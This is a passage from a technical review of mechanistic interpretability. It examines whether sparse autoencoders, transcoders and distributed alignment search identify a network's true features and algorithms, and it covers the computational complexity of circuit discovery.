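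This experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while nearly all of its directions are wrong. It doesn't show that the true dictionary was impossible to identify, since TopK found it in the simpler setting. The other designs therefore failed because of their objectives or training.

The percentages in the realistic setting are low partly because most features were rare. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs adds almost nothing to the average error, but a researcher looking for rare dangerous behaviour may care about such features.

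The artificial features also occurred independently, so co-occurrence can't explain the failures. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

### Random directions as a baseline

Researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well partly random SAEs do on these measures. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B in four ways: normally, with the dictionary directions fixed at random values, with those directions allowed to move only slightly from their random starting points, and with the encoder weights fixed at random values. They trained the remaining parameters in each case.

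They used three measures besides explained variance:

- For interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it.
- For probing, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single latent.
- For editing, the researchers transfer latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

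For interpretability, the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 after ordinary training and 0.88 with nearly fixed directions. Its other results were:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

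In Korznikov and colleagues' summary figures, their baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for ordinarily trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing and editing scores come from different baselines, each the best on that measure, and no single baseline matched ordinary training on every measure. Editing was clearly worse when the directions were completely fixed. Across all the layers and models tested, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

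The baseline with nearly fixed directions is also less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large can give it a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction learned from the data, whereas two random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. The baseline still did well when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which left much less room to learn. Probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

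Probing scores are high partly because, among the dictionary's 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance. A good score on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features, though the measures are not meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

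Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies SAEs to untrained transformers and finds that their dictionaries also contain features that pass as interpretable. If a measure gives similar scores to trained and untrained networks, a high score can't be evidence of anything the network has learned. This is vacuity, though experiments rather than a theorem point to it.

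### Do different dictionaries agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. SAEs also learned different features in tests across three language models and several SAE designs. So either accuracy and sparsity don't single out one dictionary, or training doesn't reliably find it. TopK SAEs agreed less than ReLU SAEs at the same level of sparsity, so TopK's success on artificial data doesn't seem to carry over.

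The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a large SAE and found that many of these directions were combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. They also used a method they call stitching to show that SAEs are incomplete.

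Peng and colleagues found more agreement. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that does not look for sparse codes. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones, as the paper's theory predicts.

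These results may both hold if common features are stable and rare ones are not. Peng and colleagues followed the features of a small dictionary, which should be the most common ones, while Paulo and Belrose compared all the features of very large dictionaries. The two studies also used different models, which could explain the difference instead.

Two SAEs can disagree even when the true features are identifiable, because training may have reached different local optima or each SAE may have found a different subset of the features. They can also agree on features that are wrong. If two features always appeared together, for example, every successful run would find the same merged direction.

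### What activations leave out

Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that SAEs could fail to recover the features a network uses even if they decomposed its activations perfectly. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe a layer's statistics, from features of the model, which the network's computations use.

Activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. Its activations will still trace out a version of the curve, and a dictionary will have latents for different stretches of it. The untrained transformers are an extreme case, because they have learned nothing, so any structure in their activations comes from the text and the architecture.

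Bushnaq and Chughtai's clearest example has four kinds of object (red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles) and a network that represents colour and shape separately. A dictionary with "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" needs two active latents per object. A dictionary with one latent for each kind of object is the same size but needs only one active latent, so the SAE learns the combinations.

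A second network could be identical up to this layer but have later layers that respond only to red squares. The equal-description test implies that any method that uses only this layer's activations must return the same dictionary for both networks, so the dictionary is wrong for at least one of them. This argument does not show that the dictionary is wrong for any particular trained network.

Sparsity sometimes favours separate features over combinations. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, listing them separately takes six latents, while listing every pair takes nine. Bushnaq and Chughtai accept this but point out that the network could still be using the pairs.

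A network's computations also leave by-products in its activations. For example, ten neurons might together approximate x², while the next layer uses only the one direction that carries the result. The other nine directions are just as visible in the activations. In a large layer that computes thousands of functions with shared neurons, such by-products could look interpretable but have no effect on later computation.

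Critics of the post replied that interventions can settle whether the network uses a direction, because changing an unused one should have no effect. Bushnaq and Chughtai answered that this already draws on the rest of the network, as they recommend. They also agreed that they had no conclusive argument. Their suggestions include using several layers or gradients, and decomposing the network's parameters instead of its activations. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq also questions the form of the dictionary, since a model's features need not add up to its activations.

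### Transcoders: the right output by another route

A transcoder uses more of the network than an SAE does. It has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

To learn how one SAE latent affects another, researchers have to trace the effect through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder makes this much simpler. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* extends the idea by replacing a language model's MLPs with transcoders and tracing the model's reasoning in the resulting "replacement model".

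The circuits they find belong to the replacement, however, and it may work differently from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example, which he presents as very preliminary. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns this mechanism almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with the value 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The correct mechanism needs three latents for this input, but the transcoder learned a single latent that detected it and produced the whole output. The usual latents shifted so that they stayed off on that input.

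Suppose this latent has strength ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the third input falls to 0.9 and the other latents stay off, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the original network outputs (1, 1, 0.9). The transcoder's first output therefore depends on the third input, unlike the original network's.

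Olah proposes fixing this by comparing slopes as well as outputs. He penalises differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. The penalty removed the memorising latent, although some other latents remained slightly off. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition blurs their slopes too.

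Cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used, have latents that can write to all later layers. The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* uses a hand-built network to show that they can skip steps in a network's computation. The network's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks that both are true. The trained transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

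Erasing the first layer's results changes the original network's answer but not the replacement's. The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut, because letting an active latent write to another layer adds much less to the penalty than activating a new one. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders did not. This fits the explanation, but it is only indirect evidence that the same shortcut occurs in GPT-2, because nobody knows the model's true circuits.

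### Can a dictionary be useful without being unique?

Most of these researchers don't conclude that people should stop using dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues advise researchers who keep using SAEs to choose a size that suits the task. Olah is less worried about SAEs than about transcoders. He argues that if an SAE's latents are understandable and account for the activations, they are a valid guide to what the activations contain, even if the network's computation looks complicated in those terms.

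One critic of Bushnaq and Chughtai similarly argued that an SAE dictionary can be useful even if it divides concepts up differently from the network. They replied that the same argument would defend using the network's neurons, which also contain all the information, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to find the structure the network uses. The critic called this a fair point, but answered that people can still learn from a latent for red squares which concepts the model represents, and that this is much harder to work out from the neurons.

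How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Someone who steers a model with a dictionary direction can test that direction by its effect on the model's behavior, and it doesn't need to be the only one that works. Verified bounds on an SAE's error depend on how well it reconstructs activations, so they hold even if another dictionary would do equally well. Non-uniqueness matters more for monitoring. A monitor that uses only the "dog" latent in the example above will miss every labrador, even though the dictionary still represents them. The hardest claim to support is that a network lacks some kind of feature, since the dictionary may have merged that feature with another or left it out because it is rare.

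## Does a match with an algorithm show that the network runs it?

A correct dictionary of features lists what a layer represents, but not the steps from input to output. To find those steps, researchers can write down a candidate algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. Causal abstraction is a strict test of whether they have found them, because it requires matching interventions on the algorithm and the network to have the same effect. Passing the test is good evidence that the network runs the algorithm only if other algorithms usually fail it. Whether they do depends on how much freedom researchers have in choosing where the variables are.

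### How alignment search works

The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS). As Sutter and colleagues describe it, a researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates will stand for each of the algorithm's variables. The search then trains an alignment map φ from the layer's activations to new coordinates:

1. Draw a base input and a source input, run the network on both, and apply φ to the two hidden states.
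2. In the base's coordinates, replace those that stand for the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to get back to ordinary activations, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Run the algorithm on the base input with the variable set to its value for the source input. The result is the target output.
5. Adjust φ by gradient descent so that the network's output moves towards the target. The network's own weights stay fixed.

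After many such steps, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs.

In the original version of DAS, φ is a rotation. Take the small network from the beginning whose output is h1 + h2, and let the new coordinates be s = h1 + h2 and d = h2 − h1. Apart from a constant factor, this is a rotation by 45 degrees. Suppose the base state is (3, 0) and the source state is (0, 5). Then s is 3 for the base and 5 for the source. Replacing the base's s with 5 and leaving its d at −3 gives the hidden state (4, 1). The network then outputs 5, as would an algorithm that copies s.

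DAS checks only the output after the swap and does not separately test whether the variable's value can be read from the coordinates assigned to it.

### Any algorithm matches any network that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map gives a perfect match under interchange interventions. The assumptions are:

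- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No two inputs have the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
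- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

They also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different hidden states, if one ignores numerical rounding. The assumption that every answer is reachable can fail, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to rank every token first, but they cite evidence that this is rarely a problem in practice.

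A network with only four inputs is enough to show how the proof works. The network computes XOR of two bits. Its first layer copies the bits into h1 and h2, and the rest of the network answers 1 if h1 and h2 differ by more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Here are two candidate algorithms, each with one intermediate variable v:

- The OR algorithm sets v to 1 if at least one bit is 1. It answers 1 if v is 1 and the input bits are not both 1.
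- The copy algorithm sets v to the first bit. It answers 1 if v differs from the second bit.

We can construct a perfect alignment map for either of them at the first layer:

1. Number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, and let φ send the hidden state of input k to the coordinates (k, k). The left coordinate stands for v and the right one is spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input.
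2. A swap with base i and source j gives the coordinates (j, i). When i and j differ, no input produces this pair. There are twelve such pairs.
3. Each pair records both the source and the base, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap.
4. For each pair, pick a hidden state from which the network gives that answer, and let the inverse of φ send the pair there. For the answer 1 we can use (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on, and for the answer 0 we can use (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. There are infinitely many of both, so we never need to use one twice.
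5. Extend φ to an invertible function on the whole activation space.

| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | OR algorithm's answer | Copy algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 11 | (4, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 00 | (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 01 | (2, 4) | 0 | 1 |

The two algorithms disagree about seven of the twelve swaps, yet both reach an IIA of 100% on the same network, each with its own φ. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer. Having countably many inputs matters because the possible swaps are then countable too, while uncountably many hidden states produce each answer.

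The construction puts a lookup table into the alignment map φ. Everything that distinguishes the OR algorithm from the copy algorithm is in φ, and the network contributes only distinct hidden states and the ability to produce both answers. A perfect match is therefore vacuous, meaning that we learn almost nothing about the network from it.

The theorem requires the hidden states to be distinct. One layer later, the XOR network might have the neurons ReLU(h1 − h2) and ReLU(h2 − h1). Both are zero for inputs 00 and 11, so a swap has the same effect whichever of the two is the source. The copy algorithm requires different effects because the first bit is 0 in 00 and 1 in 11, and no alignment map at this layer, however complex, can produce that difference.

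### What trained maps can do

A perfect map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, and a search picks neurons for each variable. The linear map is a rotation or reflection. The non-linear map is a RevNet, an invertible neural network that becomes more flexible as layers are added.

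Their main test was the hierarchical equality task. The input is four vectors of four numbers each, and the answer is "true" if the first two vectors are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which solved the task almost perfectly, and tried to match them to three algorithms. The first algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. The second checks only the first pair as an intermediate step. The third copies the first vector and leaves the rest to the final step.

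IIA for the two equality algorithms was close to perfect in every layer with a ten-layer RevNet, but with linear maps it was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones. From the linear result alone, a researcher might conclude that the network no longer keeps the equalities as separate variables in the third layer.

The RevNet also did well on networks with random, untrained weights. At the first layer, the most flexible map reached more than 80% IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities, compared with about 50% for guessing. The 80% figure is the best of five runs. The inputs are real-valued vectors, so the assumption of countable inputs doesn't strictly hold.

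The copying algorithm is an exception, because IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on 1,000 swaps, it fit them with over 99% accuracy, but when they trained it on the full set of 1.28 million, its accuracy on those swaps never exceeded 55%. They also checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same hidden state. The RevNet probably failed because it was too small to hold the lookup table used in the proof.

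The more realistic test was indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

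Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a RevNet, the algorithm matched all four models perfectly before any training. After training, it still partly matched the two small models, though less well than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the RevNet to extract the relevant information.

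IIA measures only runs with an intervention, so an algorithm can match a model that fails the task. In those runs, φ can change the hidden state to one that makes the network output the right name. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task in runs without an intervention.

| Alignment map | Assumed encoding | Trained equality network | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each variable has its own neurons | Generally the lowest IIA | – |
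| Linear | Each variable has its own linear subspace | Much lower IIA in the third layer than before | Rises with the model's accuracy; almost perfect only at the end of training |
| RevNet | Any invertible encoding | Almost perfect in every layer for both equality algorithms | With eight layers, almost perfect at every stage, including random weights |

The 410M model started to master the task only around training step 3,000. Most of five other training runs of this model gave similar results. In one run, the search found no good map even though the model had learned the task, probably because the map's training went badly.

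### Do held-out tests or simpler maps solve the problem?

Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't show that anyone can learn the perfect map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The lookup table in their proof has to include every input in advance. A natural response is to trust a match only if it also holds for inputs not used in the search.

All the IIA figures above come from held-out data, except those for the RevNet's training swaps. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the RevNet no longer matched the 410M model with random weights. It still matched the trained model perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. The match with the random model was therefore spurious, which testing on new sentences alone had not revealed.

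This test compared a trained network with an untrained one. It is harder to tell two algorithms apart in a network that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues have a good control for this, because they also trained networks to follow a known algorithm. Let P, Q and R be three statements, each saying that two vectors are equal. The task is to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which always has the same truth value as "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" as its intermediate variables, while the other computes Q and "P or R". They performed swaps during training and taught the network to respond as one of the algorithms would. Then they froze the network and searched for both, with these results for the second layer:

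| Variables the network learned to use | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Perfect | About 75% | Almost no difference between the algorithms |
| Q, "P or R" | Perfect | About 65% | Perfect for both |

The RevNet matched the wrong algorithm on held-out swaps, so generalisation to new examples of the same kind is not enough to show that a network runs an algorithm. A network trained to follow one algorithm might also follow the other, but the linear maps give no sign of this. It would be useful to know whether a larger change in the inputs, like the new names, could separate the two algorithms.

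The linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times, which seems to favour limiting the maps, but the training method had put each variable in its own group of neurons, an encoding that linear maps can find. A network may instead use a non-linear code, like the onion codes of small recurrent networks, and a linear search could then miss a variable that the network uses. Unrestricted maps could find that variable, but they also let researchers find any algorithm they like. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

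IIA can be low with a linear map and high with a RevNet, as in the third layer of the equality network. The network may then encode the variable non-linearly, or the RevNet may be computing it, and IIA can't distinguish these explanations. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that the IIA of linear maps followed Pythia's accuracy during training, but say they cannot formalize this intuition. This IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so linear maps may also learn part of the task.

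Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what a network has learned. They proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or penalising it for the length of its description. None of these proposals settled the question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that there may be no general answer, because the right restrictions could depend on the task and on whether the system is a brain or an artificial network. It also argues that generalisation to unfamiliar inputs matters more as search methods become more powerful and so more prone to overfitting.

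### How many explanations does a small network have?

Several explanations can fit the same network even when researchers use much simpler criteria than a match through an unrestricted map like the RevNet. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by listing the possible explanations of networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search.

They distinguish two ways of looking for an explanation. A researcher can find a circuit and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For the circuit-first approach, they deleted parts of the network and kept every circuit that still computed the right answers on its own. They then tried to label each neuron with a logic gate whose values fit both the neuron's activations and the labels of the neurons feeding into it. For the algorithm-first approach, they searched for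 groups of neurons that gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They counted only the matches they call minimal, to exclude trivial variants.

A neuron can have several labels. Suppose its activation is x1 + x2 for two input bits, so it is 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. The neuron computes OR if we treat activations of 1 or more as "true", but AND if we treat only 2 as "true". Later neurons may rule out some readings, but they often leave several.

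Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR without errors. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. With the algorithm-first approach, they tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal matches, including some for each algorithm.

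They then trained many networks on logic gates and varied the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five:

| Approach | Median number of explanations, two neurons per layer | Median number of explanations, five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians leave out networks where the search found no explanation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

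The explanations disagree less than one might think from these large numbers, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two circuits that differ by one dispensable neuron therefore count separately. It is more serious that two different algorithms can both have a perfect IIA in one network, because they describe the network's intermediate steps differently.

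Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as they increased the number of gates to four, but not beyond that. They expected networks with more tasks to use a smaller part of their structure for each one. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations overall.

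A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. A complete search was impossible, but the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. A larger network doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, although this one is still tiny compared with a language model.

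Méloux and colleagues found that breaking ties by choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. A more promising idea is to require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

As with sparse dictionaries, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world with different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The lack of a unique explanation is still a problem, though, for the claim that a network runs one algorithm and not another.

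### Swaps that use a path the network normally leaves idle

Restricting alignment maps to single directions doesn't guarantee that a match reflects the network's normal operation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an illusion that affects subspace activation patching. In this kind of interchange intervention, researchers transfer only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace, which may be a single direction v of length 1:

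h_patched = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v.

The illusion arises when v combines two directions: one that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but normally stays constant. Suppose a layer has three coordinates, h1, h2 and h3, and the rest of the network computes h3 + 3h2. Both h1 and h3 are 1 when the input has some property and −1 when it doesn't, while h2 is zero on every input. The output is therefore 1 or −1, and it depends on the property only through h3.

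| Part transferred from (1, 0, 1) into (−1, 0, −1) | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 2 |

Transferring h3 changes the sign of the output, as it should, because the network uses h3. Transferring h1 or h2 alone changes nothing, but transferring the diagonal direction between them also changes the sign. The difference in h1 pushes the state along the diagonal, which activates h2, and h2 overrides h3. The same happens in the opposite direction, so a search that scores only the sign of the output would give the diagonal a perfect IIA.

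Makelov and colleagues show that the illusion also affects subspaces with more than one dimension. A rotation is enough to produce it, whereas Sutter and colleagues' theorem requires extremely flexible maps.

Wu and colleagues defended DAS in a 2024 reply. They argued, in Méloux and colleagues' summary, that an explanation found by DAS still predicts what the model will do after an intervention and still lets people control the model. They also argued that an intervention is not inherently wrong because it uses directions the rest of the network ignores, and that the supposed illusions may be artefacts of the evaluation. According to Sutter and colleagues, the disagreement depends partly on the definition of causality.

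Méloux and colleagues think the debate is resolved once both sides say what they want from an explanation. In the example, the diagonal direction controls the sign of the output, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is useful for steering. But h2 is zero on every ordinary input, so the network does not normally use the diagonal to compute its answer. Makelov and colleagues' objection therefore holds if the question is which algorithm the network runs.

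Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem that does not need an idle direction. They imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can link the two by using a direction halfway between them. Swapping "the woman" into a sentence about "the man" can then change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

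The verb direction is active in normal use, unlike h2 in the example above. The parasite feature also connects two different concepts instead of being a second location for the same one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more expressive than rotations, found such features in subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition.

The thought experiment also suggests a check, which is to use the same sentence about a woman as both base and source. The swap then changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is", but the false algorithm predicts "are". A test with enough of these unaltered runs would therefore expose this particular feature. Ordinary IIA can miss it if the test pairs nearly always differ in gender.

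### Proposed repairs

In a 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, argues that interpretability needs similar controls, and that researchers should repeat their whole analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism they are looking for.

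The simplest control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate a representation at random, or use a checkpoint from early in training. These controls test different things; randomising one block, for example, can help show whether a result depends on what that block has learned. The paper applies a formal version of the test to probes. This removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

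The Pythia results show how this comparison would work for alignment search. The eight-layer RevNet has almost the same IIA on the trained 410M model as on the random one, so its perfect score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear map would pass because its IIA is much higher on the trained model than on the random one, and the RevNet would also pass in the test with new names.

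Researchers can't use a random network to choose between two algorithms if both fit the trained network better than they fit the random one. They need networks whose algorithm they know, such as those trained on P, Q and R. They can check whether their method finds the right algorithm in these networks and rejects the other before applying it to a network they don't understand. This check is only informative if the known networks encode their variables in a similar way to the unknown one.

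*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with random networks a low bar, and recommends that researchers also state the assumptions under which their explanation would be unique. These include which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, how often each comes up, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how errors are measured. In alignment search, the choice of swaps determines the questions and their frequency, the class of alignment maps determines the allowed explanations, and IIA is the measure of error.

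The right remedy depends on why several explanations fit. If the data don't constrain the explanation enough, as when a flexible probe can fit the same labels in many ways, researchers can restrict the explanations they allow. But a network may also contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. Restricting the explanations won't show which pathway the network relies on, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions. It concedes that identifiability is still only an analogy in interpretability, because researchers have not yet expressed their questions as formal problems of statistical inference.

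*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from an abstraction already known to be correct, with the network, the algorithm and the assignment of variables to blocks of coordinates all given. It examines which changes of coordinates keep the abstraction valid. This matters because representation-learning methods often recover each block only up to an unknown transformation.

Suppose the variables a and b each have one coordinate. Doubling the coordinate for a is harmless, because a swap still transfers all of a and nothing else. But if a method returns the coordinates a and a + b, replacing a while leaving the sum unchanged also changes b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 2, the sum is 3, so replacing a with 5 turns b into −2. A swap can therefore keep its meaning when coordinates change within each variable's block, but not when the change mixes the blocks.

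Researchers can use results of this kind to work out how precisely they need to recover a representation, but not to check whether they have the right algorithm, because the theory assumes that they do.

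## What do limits on computation rule out?

A good description of a network can exist but take too much computation to find. For example, the smallest circuit for a task must exist, because a network has finitely many subsets of neurons and the whole network always reproduces its own behaviour, but finding that circuit may take impractically long. In the small network with output h1 − 2h2, by contrast, no rule recovers the output from the sum of the hidden neurons, so more computing power would not help.

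A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to join 20 towns with 19 roads, yet we can find the shortest network by repeatedly adding the shortest road that doesn't close a loop. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) mentions this problem, called the minimum spanning tree, as an example.

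### What counts as intractable?

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the case. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if its own solutions can also be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this conjecture (P ≠ NP), and the results below depend on it or on related ones.

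When finding the best solution to a problem is intractable, a nearly optimal one may be enough. A problem is inapproximable within a given margin if finding a solution that close to the best is also intractable. A proof that getting within 1% of the best is intractable may not rule out an efficient algorithm that gets within a factor of two.

The difficulty may also come from one aspect of a problem that stays small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the fast-growing part of the running time depends only on that aspect. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two NP-complete questions about graphs. Vertex Cover asks whether some k nodes touch every edge, and Clique asks whether some k nodes are all connected to each other. An algorithm can solve Vertex Cover in about 2ᵏ steps times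 the size of the graph, and 2ᵏ is only 1,024 when k = 10. For Clique, trying every group of 10 nodes in a graph of 1,000 means checking 2.6 × 10²³ groups, and researchers believe that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

### Which circuits are hard to find?

Adolfi and colleagues study circuits of individual neurons in multilayer perceptrons. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are deleted. Depending on the definition, the outputs must match on given inputs or on every possible input. A sufficient circuit is minimal if deleting any one or more of its neurons changes the output. It is minimum if no sufficient circuit has fewer neurons. In a quasi-minimal circuit, the researcher knows at least one neuron whose deletion changes the output, but others may be superfluous.

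| What the researcher looks for | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed to be harder still) |
| A limited number of neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons that carry one input's output over to other inputs when their activations are copied | NP-complete | NP-hard |
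| A limited number of neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

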